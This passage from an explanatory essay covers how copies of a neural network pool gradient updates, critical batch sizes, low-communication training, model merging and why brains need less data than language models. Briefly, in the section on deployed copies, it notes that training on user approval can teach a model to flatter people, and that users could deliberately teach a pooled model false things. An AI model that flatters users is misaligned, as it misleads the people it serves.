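A single machine that took the two examples in turn would change the weight more. The first example would move the weight to 0.9, the gradient for the second would then be −2.2, and the weight would end at 1.01. The copies change it less because averaging halves each one's contribution. Doubling the multiplier makes up for this and takes the weight to 1.05. But the second copy computed its gradient at the starting weight, without the first copy's correction, so it got −3 instead of −2.2. This overlap barely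 matters with two copies, but with a million, most of the corrections would be duplicates.

### The limit on useful copies

The gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, the average over all the data the network might see. Averaging B independent examples divides the variance of the noise by B. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much faster a network learns as a result. Suppose, to keep the formula short, that the error surface curves equally in all directions, with curvature c. Let |g|² be the squared length of the true gradient, and v the variance of the gradient from one example, added up over all the weights. A step of size η then changes the error on average by

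−η|g|² + ½η²c(|g|² + v/B)

With the best choice of η, the improvement is

(|g|²/2c) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = v/|g|²

Doubling the batch size almost doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than B_noise, but adds almost nothing when it is much larger, because the gradient estimate is already nearly exact. When the batch size equals B_noise, each step makes half the greatest possible progress.

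For a whole training run, this leads to two formulas for reaching a given level of performance:

steps: S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

examples: E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps needed with a perfect gradient, and E_min is the number of examples needed with very small batches. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples. McCandlish and colleagues found that the predicted trade-off between steps and examples closely matched most of their experiments with images, text and games.

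Suppose a language model needs at least 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and the critical batch size is 20 million tokens, so that S_min is 500,000 steps. Each copy processes 20,000 tokens per step, and a step takes one second however many copies there are. A single copy would take about 16 years to train.

| Copies | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
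| 100 | 2 million | 5.5 million | 11 trillion | 64 days |
| 1,000 | 20 million | 1 million | 20 trillion | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 550,000 | 110 trillion | 6.4 days |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 saves 52 days and increases the computation by about 80%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves only five more days but multiplies the computation by 5.5. No number of copies can bring the time below 5.8 days. Adding copies never reduces the amount of data, and adding too many increases it steeply.

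In experiments by McCandlish and colleagues, critical batch sizes ranged from 20 images, for a small network that learned to reconstruct pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for the team computer game Dota 2. The critical size also tends to rise during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the network improves while the noise stays about the same. McCandlish and colleagues expected it to be large for tasks with rare rewards or long delays, where it is hard to tell from a single attempt which actions helped. Many copies should therefore be especially useful for learning long and difficult tasks.

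The formulas are less reliable for small batches. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that they imply a batch of one example makes the best use of data. In practice, language models trained with AdamW, the standard version of the Adam method, do worse when the batch is too small. Schaipp found that developers can choose any batch size within a roughly fourfold range around the best size and waste no more than 5% of their computation.

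### Critical batch sizes for language models

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved versions of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, from different points in training, and trained each version for another 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes. They recorded the critical batch size, which is the largest batch that did as well as the smaller ones. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models.

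Merrill and colleagues shortened a training run by starting the smaller model with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling that number twice as training went on. The model took 43% fewer steps than one that kept the small batch throughout, and its final error was slightly lower. A model that used 4,096 documents per batch from the beginning took 75% fewer steps but ended up slightly worse than the small-batch model.

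The critical batch size appears to depend much more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. If developers increase the batch at that rate, training on 100 times as much data takes only ten times as many steps, and so about ten times as long, provided they also have ten times as many copies.

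Bergsma and colleagues also quote a formula from Zhang and colleagues, 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For 10 trillion training tokens, it gives a critical batch size of about 30 million tokens, although Zhang and colleagues fitted it to a model with only 302 million weights. Schaipp's formula for the best batch size gives 15 million, and an older formula from the Chinese company DeepSeek gives 76 million. These formulas measure slightly different things and all are extrapolations, so an estimate can't be much more precise than tens of millions of tokens.

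Real training runs can be well below that. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion weights trained on 10.5 trillion tokens in two million steps. Its batches held about 4 million tokens at first and 8 million later. By the estimates above, its developers could have used several times as many copies without needing much more data.

The limit also depends on the training method. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer methods that, unlike AdamW, adjust each table of weights as a whole. It reports that both still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW no longer did. One model had 30 billion weights and trained on 3 trillion tokens with a method called Muon. Tripling its batch from 25 to 75 million tokens hardly changed its score on the MMLU test of general knowledge (from 73.7% to 74.0%),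 but lowered its score on a harder version from 58.2% to 55.6%.

These models also handle large batches unusually well. Each is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. With 6 of 128 experts active per token, each expert learns from about 5% of the batch. Most of the weights are in the experts, so most of the weights learn from a fairly small batch even when the full batch is very large.

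Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used it to train language models, with eight answers per prompt. Doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of updates needed over a range of sizes, but batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts did not follow this pattern.

### A trillion bits and a hundred bits

Hinton also contrasts his estimate of a trillion bits per exchange between copies with human speech. A sentence contains about 100 bits, according to *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of online notes on one of his lectures. An exchange between copies would therefore carry about ten billion times as much information as a sentence.

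Most of those trillion bits are redundant, however. A copy's gradient depends only on its weights and the text it has just processed. All the copies have the same weights, so any of them could compute another's gradient from the same text. The gradient therefore can't contain more information about the world than the text does.

A language model's error measures how much information that is. In Merrill and colleagues' experiment, the error at the end of the main training run was 2.59 per token, or 3.7 bits, the average needed to send each token to someone who already has the model's predictions. A batch of 17 million tokens contains about 63 million bits, or one sixteen-thousandth of a trillion. At 25 tokens per sentence, that is 670,000 sentences of about 93 bits each, close to Hinton's figure of 100.

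The ratio of ten billion to one thus shrinks to the number of sentences in the batch, which is still a large advantage. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 840 hours to read the whole batch, while each copy reads only its own share and gets the weight changes from the rest within seconds. Sharing weight changes saves each copy from having to process what the others have processed, but it doesn't help the copies learn more from each sentence.

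A network also does not keep most of what it receives. If the copies of the 32-billion-weight model described above exchanged one number per weight at every step, they exchanged 32 billion numbers two million times, but the finished model stores only 32 billion numbers. Nearly all of what they exchanged was small corrections that later corrections added to, cancelled or replaced.

### Training with fewer exchanges

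If so much of the traffic is redundant, training should work with far less of it. This matters because exchanging gradients is slow unless the chips are close together. At two bytes per weight, the gradients for a model with a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. Each copy takes many steps on its own data without contacting the others. The copies then average how far their weights have moved since the last exchange, and use that average and the direction of previous updates to compute new weights, from which they all start the next round. The result is no longer exactly the same as training with a larger batch, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and compute their gradients from different weights.

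*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism and with a new method that also compresses the data the machines exchange. Two machines trained a small language model on web text.

| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 34.1 | 200,000 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 35.4 | 94 GB |
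| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 36.4 | 24 GB |
| New method, every 128 steps | 35.5 | 6.7 GB |

The new method exchanged 30,000 times less data than ordinary training, and its perplexity was only 4% higher. Some of that factor may come from how the traffic was counted, since DiLoCo is listed with a saving of more than 2,000-fold, while exchanging every 128 steps should by itself save a factor of 128. On an image network the saving was about 220-fold. The differences in perplexity are also partly noise. With four machines, DiLoCo's perplexity was 33.3, slightly better than the 34.1 of ordinary training.

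Other methods have made similar savings. Clark (2024) reports that the company Nous Research trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 105 billion tokens using 857 times less bandwidth, and that the model scored about as well as a conventionally trained one. *DiLoCoX* (2025) was designed for models with more than 100 billion weights on slow connections. *LoRDO* (2026) exchanges data infrequently and builds its updates from much smaller tables of numbers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, aims to make training across many machines more robust. By November 2026, researchers were calculating what training in several data centres at once would require of long-distance optical fibre (*A Link Budget for Learning*, 2026).

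These methods let developers combine chips in different places to run more copies than one site could power. The methods don't raise the critical batch size much or reduce the data a model needs.

### Why separately trained networks cannot be averaged

DiLoCo works because the copies begin each round with the same weights and don't drift far apart. Two networks that started from different random weights generally can't be usefully averaged, even if they have the same design and learned the same task equally well.

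The small network from the discussion of backpropagation shows why. Its first hidden unit has incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.25 and an outgoing weight of 1. Its second has incoming weights of 1 and −0.25 and an outgoing weight of −2. Suppose another network has learned exactly the same thing with the two units in the opposite order. Both networks give the same output for every input. Averaging them gives

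incoming weights of both units: (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0

outgoing weights of both units: (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5

The averaged network has two identical units, and its output doesn't depend on its second input. When the inputs are 0 and 4, each original network outputs 1, but the averaged network outputs 0.

The number of ways to order the units in a 1,000-unit layer has more than 2,500 digits, and which unit learns what is a matter of chance because the starting weights are random. Researchers can sometimes find the corresponding units in two networks and reorder one network to match the other. This works less well when the networks have divided up the task differently, because some units then have no counterpart.

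Copies of one trained model are much easier to combine. Developers often fine-tune several copies on different data or with different settings, then average their weights, which is called model merging. The copies start with the same arrangement of units, so a given weight still has much the same role in each. Averaging becomes less reliable as the copies move further from their common starting point.

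This also limits Hinton's picture of 10,000 learners who each take a different course and then all know everything. Suppose one course raises a certain weight by 1 and no other course affects it. After averaging, the weight has risen by only 0.0001, and the lesson is nearly lost. Adding the changes would preserve it, but changes from different courses would interfere wherever they affect the same weight. To learn all 10,000 courses reliably, the copies have to exchange changes throughout training. This amounts to training a single network on every course at once, and it takes as many steps.

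Averaging the synapse strengths of two brains wouldn't work, even if surgeons could read and set every one, because the synapses of two brains don't match up. This is true even of identical twins, because their shared genome doesn't specify each connection and their neurons grow and learn differently from before birth. So averaging requires learners that not only have readable weights but were also copied very recently from the same original.

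### Teaching, writing and imitation

People pool knowledge by methods that work between very different brains, and machines can use some of these methods too. In distillation, for example, developers train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which may have a different size and design.

Language also lets people choose what to pass on. A chemist who spends five years finding a reaction that works can describe it on a page, and readers don't have to repeat the failed attempts. A sentence can convey a conclusion that someone has tested, whereas a gradient conveys how to adjust to one batch of mostly unremarkable examples. A hundred well-chosen bits can change what a listener does in thousands of situations, because the listener already knows enough to interpret them.

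Each person has to learn the material for themselves. If a course takes 100 hours, 1,000 students spend 100,000 hours on it. Once one network has learned the material, making 1,000 copies takes little more than the time to transfer a file. Copying also transmits skills that nobody understands or can put into words. Surgeons can't write down everything they do, so trainees need years of imitation and practice, whereas a copied network has all the original's skills immediately.

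Writing has been a slow but extremely effective way to share knowledge, because each text can reach millions of people and outlast its author. Chatbots learned most of their information from writing, and data parallelism allowed a single network to process much of it within months.

### What deployed copies share

Hinton's claim that all copies know whatever one of them learns is true of copies training together, but generally not of the copies people use. As of 2026, chatbot developers still normally freeze the weights before release, so if one copy finds a fix for a rare software fault while helping a user, the copy serving the next user is no better at fixing that fault.

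A model keeps what it works out in a conversation only as long as the text stays within its context window. Developers can save some of it as notes for later conversations, and a thousand copies working on the same project can all read one shared file. People also pool what they learn by writing it down, though models read much faster. But each copy has to process the notes every time it uses them, and the notes can contain only what a model has managed to put into words.

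Developers can also collect conversations, where their policies and users' choices allow it, and use them to train the next version. All copies of that version benefit, but only after weeks or months. The delay is shorter for some narrow products. For example, a program that suggests the next line of code gets feedback as soon as the programmer accepts or rejects the line, so its developers can retrain it frequently.

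Most conversations provide no such feedback. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up, and a user who sounds pleased may have received a wrong answer. Training on approval alone can teach a model to flatter people. Even with good feedback, training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training avoids much of this by mixing many kinds of text in every batch, but deployment data reflects whatever users are asking about at the time.

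Pooling would also carry one user's data to all the others. A model that learned from a company's private documents might repeat them to a competitor. Someone could also deliberately teach the model something false or harmful, which would affect every copy. Developers test a model's abilities and safety before release, and the results would no longer apply once its weights changed.

Hardware adds to the cost, because training a model takes much more memory than running it, and the chips that serve users often couldn't do both. Giving each user a separately trained copy would avoid the privacy problem, but the copies would no longer pool what they learned. They would gradually become more different from each other, which would make it increasingly hard for developers to merge their learning.

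## Why brains need less data

Developers can train a model on an enormous amount of text by pooling weight changes, and they rely on this method because language models need so much text. A child learns to talk, reason and pick up new skills from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a chatbot. Several explanations have some evidence, but none clearly accounts for the whole difference. There may be no difference in simple vision tasks, and since 2025 researchers have found ways to train language models on 5 to 17 times less text by using much more computation.

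### The size of the gap

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate quoted in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million words by age 13, compared with about 15 trillion tokens of training data for Meta's Llama 3 (2024). An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so Llama 3 processed roughly 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many as the child. The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give five. A speaker in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post calculated that a person would need 24,000 years to read a trillion words.

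Reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute adds about 5.5 million words a year, so even a keen reader reaches only a few hundred million words by middle age.

However, these figures measure how much each learner took in, which may be far more than it needed for any particular skill. Llama 3 also learned law, medicine, programming and many languages, which no child does. A more informative test is to train a model on as many words as a child hears and see what it can do.

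### Language models on a child's ration of words

In the main track of BabyLM, an annual competition now in its fourth year, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words. The text is typically a mixture of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. Since 2025, the rules have limited training to about ten passes through the text.

The best-known test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results for a standard GPT-2 network and for a newer design that learns for itself how to split words into pieces:

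| Test (% correct) | Guessing | GPT-2 | Newer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Inferring the properties of a new kind of thing (COMPS) | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Keeping track of what is in which box | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The models learned a good deal of grammar but very little else. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best English grammar score on the 2026 multilingual leaderboard as 80.75% in May. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Much of the gap between models and children therefore disappears for grammar, but children are still ahead, since a four-year-old speaks fluently after hearing perhaps 8 to 28 million words.

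The gap is much wider for flexible use of language. The organisers considered testing models on some tasks with a prompt alone, without examples, instead of training them further on each task, but concluded that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the circuits for learning from a prompt, including from any examples in it, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 20 to 40 times the BabyLM allowance. This weakens Hinton's reply to the CBMM panel that a trained language model, much like an undergraduate, needs few examples for a new task, because the model must first process billions of tokens. Another group tested whether BabyLM models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant, and found that they did much worse than children.

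Progress on the main track has been slow. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, was a baseline in 2025 and scored up to 63.0 on the language tests, while the best new entry scored 58.4. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, beat the multilingual track's baseline by 11 points, partly by having a large language model summarise the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. That model had learned from far more text than any child hears, so the result is better evidence that a good teacher helps than that the learner needs less data. Edman and Fraser also mention that some of the text meant to resemble a child's experience lowers scores.

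### Sight, sound and touch

One explanation is that children get most of their data through their senses, so counting only words underestimates how much they get. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, disputes this in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). He argues that the eyes take in a huge amount of raw data, but nearly all of it is predictable from what came just before. He notes that attempts to measure the content of a picture usually find it equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

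Hinton estimates that a child's eyes make a billion fixations in ten years. At 300 tokens each, they would provide roughly 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of Llama 3's training text. Counting sensory input could therefore reduce the data gap from a factor of 110,000 to about 50, but only if every glance were as informative as a new photograph. Most glances fall on things the child has seen many times.

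Branwen also points out that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is a strong argument against a special role for vision or hearing, but a weaker one against a role for the senses in general, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves around.

Training models on pictures as well as text has not helped much. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both beat the baselines, and in 2025 the only competitor in that track also did worse than the baselines. The organisers suspect that the rules were partly responsible, since entrants had to use ready-made descriptions of the images instead of training the visual part themselves. Captioned photographs also differ greatly from the experience of a child, who sees, grasps and drops the same cup and hears it named. These results therefore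 don't rule out a benefit from richer experience.

### Newborn chicks and vision transformers

The cleanest comparison between an animal and a network is in vision. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) uses an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber with a single object, shown on a screen and rotating through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks saw that object from 11 new viewpoint ranges, with an unfamiliar object on the opposite screen. They tended to stay near the familiar object, which shows that they recognised it from angles they had never seen.

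The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around in it, recording what it would see. They collected 80,000 small images in each of four versions of the chamber. At ten images a second, that is a little over two hours of experience. They then trained vision transformers on the images without any labels, using time as the teacher. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and training reduces

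loss = −log [(e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / sum of e^(s/τ) over the other images]

where s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the list is to those for the next two images, each s in the sum is the similarity to another image in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when views a fraction of a second apart get similar lists and unrelated views get different ones. Since an object rarely turns into something else in 300 milliseconds, the network learns to treat different views of it as alike.

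The transformers recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did. Larger networks needed no more images than smaller ones. Convolutional networks did 7.3% better than the transformers, as one would expect if weight sharing reduces the amount of data a network needs.

The comparison slightly favours the networks. To read out a network's answer, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of it with labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of view. The chicks got no labels. When the classifier was trained on only one range, the networks still roughly matched the chicks, and a version with no labels scored above chance. Each network also had the advantage of going through its images 100 times. On the other hand, Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in 430,000 images on its first day, assuming ten a second for 12 hours, and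 the networks had fewer distinct images than that.

A standard network can learn to recognise an object from about as much visual experience as a newborn animal gets. The task is easy, with only two objects to tell apart, so this result is little evidence about learning to plan or to understand a story. But it makes it unlikely that artificial networks need more data than brains for every kind of learning, and suggests that they need more for language for more specific reasons.

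### Choosing what to learn

Children can choose what to look at and ask about, whereas a language model in training is given whatever text comes next. In some problems, choosing the examples greatly reduces how many are needed. Suppose a baker wants to find the oven temperature at which a cake burns, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes 10 cakes, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Testing random temperatures takes about 2,000 cakes.

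Branwen accepts that this could in theory explain the entire gap, but doubts that children choose nearly that well. They will watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit in a video game because he found the sound effect hilarious.

Repetition is less wasteful than it looks when data are scarce. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that language models learn almost as much from the second, third and fourth passes through a text as from new text. That is little reason to think that repeating the same mistake a thousand times is useful, though. Learners also don't always need to choose their data, since children learn their language without choosing most of what they hear.

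BabyLM has tested a related idea, in which a larger model responds to what a student model writes. In the best entry of this kind in 2025, the teacher model scored the student's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. The student got an overall score of 37.6, compared with 43.5 for the best baseline trained only on text. These students received feedback but did not choose what they were taught, so a model that generates good questions might still do much better.

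### Evolution and the size of the genome

A newborn brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which some researchers count as training. But evolution has to pass on its results through DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can store about 6 billion bits, or roughly 700 megabytes, the figure the speaker gives in The Singju Post's transcript. A brain has 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is about 90 times as large as the genome.

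Evolution therefore can't have set most synapses individually, or passed on as much information as a large language model's training text contains. The entire genome holds as much information as 1.6 billion tokens of text, at the average of 3.7 bits per token in the experiment by Merrill and colleagues. Much of that information has nothing to do with the brain. Llama 3 trained on about 9,000 times as many tokens.

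A short instruction can save a great deal of data. Making a network use the same detector at every position takes a few lines of code, and it reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 50 on the artificial images used by Lahoti and colleagues. If only 1% of the genome described how the brain should learn, that would be 7 megabytes, or 140,000 lines of code with 50 characters each. Evolution could easily have stored good wiring, learning rules and developmental schedules in that space. Its role is more like designing a network and its training method than supplying the text the network is trained on.

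If people have such instructions, they probably share most of them with other animals. Branwen notes that searches for major mutations unique to humans have found little, and that the human brain looks like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains. Larger brains and having other people to learn from may explain more of people's large advantage over chimpanzees in learning language than new brain mechanisms do.

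### Inborn rewards

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks the most valuable instructions describe what the brain should learn to do (interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). In AI, a loss function is the formula for the error that training reduces. Developers like simple loss functions, such as how badly the model predicted the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many complicated ones for different brain areas, and that they switch on at different ages and form a curriculum.

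It is hard to see how DNA could specify a reward for something like the respect of a famous scientist, since the brain's reward system evolved long before there were scientists. To explain such rewards, Marblestone relies on a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and builds a model of the world, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains inborn reactions.

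For example, the Steering Subsystem has its own crude visual system. When something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, it makes the person flinch. Part of the amygdala, a learning area deep in the brain, meanwhile tries to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just before. A simple rule for this would be

change in weight = η × (flinch − predicted flinch) × activity of input

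where η is the step size and the flinch counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the concept of a spider was active before a flinch, its connection to the predictor becomes stronger. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" activate the same concept and cause fear, although the inborn detector can't understand speech. Similar predictors could learn which situations involve friends, high status or the taste of salt.

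This might save data because one event provides targets for many predictors at once, and because an inborn interest in faces and voices would direct a baby's attention to the most useful parts of its surroundings. But Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and nobody has shown that a network with such rewards can learn language from as few words as a child hears. The theory is most convincing about how people come to want and fear things, and it is less clear which inborn reaction would teach someone a subject like algebra.

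Some indirect evidence suggests that better loss functions help networks learn from less data. Marblestone suggests that each area of the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas most language models learn only to predict what comes next. GPT-BERT does a little of both, since it also learns to fill in missing words. In the 2025 BabyLM tests, the version trained equally on the two tasks scored 62.7, compared with 55.4 for GPT-2 trained on the same text. The networks also differed in design, so the loss function may explain only part of the gap.

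### Many connections and little experience

Hinton's own explanation is a trade-off between connections and data. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, so it has about 100,000 connections per second of experience. Language models have far fewer connections and far more data. The 32-billion-weight LLM-jp-4 model, for example, trained on about 330 tokens per weight. In an interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton suggested that chatbots are better than brains at getting knowledge into their connections. If so, the reason may be that they have to fit more knowledge into fewer connections. A brain has connections to spare but relatively little experience, so it has to learn as much as possible from each experience.

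Artificial networks and brains balance size against data differently because their constraints differ. Training compute grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. When text is free and chips are expensive, it makes sense to train a fairly small model on a lot of text, especially since small models are also cheaper to run. An animal has limited time to learn but can grow more synapses, so it makes sense for its brain to use many synapses and learn from less data.

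If this is right, giving artificial networks many more weights than data should make them learn more from each example. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual settings, models that were too large, or that were trained on the text too many times, began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

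The cure was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that only weights the data keep reinforcing stay large. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. Larger models then did better, and the loss on new text followed

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. The formula gives 3.60 for 300 million weights, 3.47 for 1.4 billion and 3.43 for an infinite number. So extra weights soon stop helping, even with the right settings. A brain must be doing something else with its surplus connections if they are the reason it learns so much from so little.

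One possible use for extra weights is to form several learners instead of one. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same text, with different random starting weights, and combined their predictions. Together, three models with 300 million weights each did better than the predicted result for a single model of infinite size. The reason may be that a word is often predictable from several clues, such as the grammar of the sentence and the topic of the page, and a single network tends to rely on one of them.

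Averaging predictions also reduces the loss from bad mistakes. If two models assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 to the right word, their losses are −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and −ln 0.4 = 0.92, or 1.61 on average. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.25, which has a loss of 1.39. The consensus among cortical columns in Hinton's 2021 scheme would give a brain some of the same benefit.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to get many models with less computation. They trained a network with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child encounters, and repeatedly raised and lowered the step size. Large steps moved the network out of its current solution, and small ones let it settle into a new one, which they saved as a copy. Each new copy also learned to match the probabilities its predecessor gave to every possible next word. These probabilities contain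 more information than the text itself. The text shows only that a sentence ended in "sofa", while the probabilities may also show that "chair" was likely and "cloud" was not. The researchers then used some held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

| Method | Text available | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay and many models (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 5.2-fold |
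| Many models, further training on mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | 4 billion tokens | 17.5-fold |
| Eight separate models, 256 passes in total (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | about 10-fold |
| q0, 960 passes in total (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | about 12.9-fold |

The savings are relative to different standard methods, so they aren't directly comparable, and the first is an estimate for unlimited computation. All these models still use backpropagation, so the savings show that much of the inefficiency came from how developers used it. The savings also require more computation. In 960 passes, q0 processed 96 billion tokens to get the same result as 1.3 billion fresh ones, about 74 times as many. Running a large collection of models also takes a lot of computation, though Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate a collection eight times its size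 and kept 83% of the improvement.

Branwen has a more radical proposal for what brains do with their surplus connections, which is speculation and which he himself rates "unlikely". He suggests that they are enormous networks that learn in very large steps from a small and varied set of experiences. Large steps make it impossible to settle in a narrow valley of the error surface. If a valley has curvature c and the network is a distance x from the bottom, a step of size η moves it to

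new x = (1 − ηc) × x

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a curvature of c = 30, the network's distance from the bottom of the valley doubles at every step until it leaves the valley, which researchers call catapulting. With c = 5, the distance halves at every step and the network stays, so only broad valleys can hold it at this learning rate. Many researchers think broad valleys correspond to general rules and narrow ones to memorised details, though others dispute this. If they do, a learner with a high learning rate would perform badly for a long time, forget most particulars and end up with an unusually good grasp of general principles, as children seem to.

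Branwen suggests testing the idea by training a model with several trillion weights for relatively few steps and checking whether it handles arithmetic and deliberately misleading images better than ordinary models do. The limited-data results support parts of the idea, since strong weight decay and a step size that rises and falls both helped. But those models needed many passes through the data, and adding weights to a single network soon stopped helping.

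A better learning rule could also explain some of the remaining difference in how much data brains and artificial networks need. Prospective configuration, the rule that Song and colleagues proposed, learned more than backpropagation from few examples in small networks. Branwen objects that every biologically plausible rule so far has performed worse than backpropagation or about the same. But most of those comparisons used plenty of data, so they were unlikely to reveal an advantage in learning from less.

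### Forecasts where data are plentiful and where they are scarce

The data gap matters little where a computer can produce its own examples. A program can play millions of games against itself, run code to see whether it works, or check a mathematical proof. An AI that needs 1,000 times as many attempts as a person can make them if it has enough computing power. Forecasts for these abilities shouldn't be years later just because people need less data to learn them.

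Ordinary text is becoming scarce relative to computation. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computation developers use for training grows fourfold. At that rate the web would take 56 years to grow 5.2-fold, which would match their data saving. The extra processing in q0 corresponds to about three years of growth in computation. Kim and colleagues' formulas predict that the savings will hold at larger scales, but frontier models train on tens of thousands of times as much text as these experiments used. If the savings do hold, a shortage of text is unlikely to stop progress soon.

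The gap matters most for skills in which feedback is slow, expensive and impossible to simulate, such as running a company or judging which research projects will succeed. Suppose a scientist develops good judgement from 30 two-year projects, counting those of colleagues. A learner that needs 1,000 times as many examples would need 30,000 projects. Thousands of copies could work on them at once and pool what they learn, so it might still take only two years, but somebody would have to pay for all the projects. A 13-fold saving would reduce the number to about 2,300, and knowledge from books and papers might reduce it much further. When events happen only a few times in a generation, as financial crises do, extra copies can't provide examples any faster.

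In such fields, when AI matches experts may depend on whether developers find a more data-efficient way to learn. The instructions for one can fit into less than 700 megabytes, as they do in the genome, so a sudden improvement of the kind Byrnes expects is conceivable. We can't infer from the genome how long the search will take.

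## Computation, memory and energy for the same abilities

A learner can often use less of one resource by using more of another. The q0 method, for example, needed much less text because it used much more computation. So a kind of learner that needs less data or fewer parameters isn't necessarily more efficient overall.

On the best available estimates, training one of the largest language models takes about 500 times as much computation as it would take to match a human brain for 32 years. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. A trained model probably needs less computation than a brain to produce each word.

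### Estimating the brain's computation

Nobody can count a brain's operations directly, because a brain doesn't do arithmetic on stored numbers. So in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to perform the same tasks, given the right software. He compared this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer.

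Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that counts the signals between neurons:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

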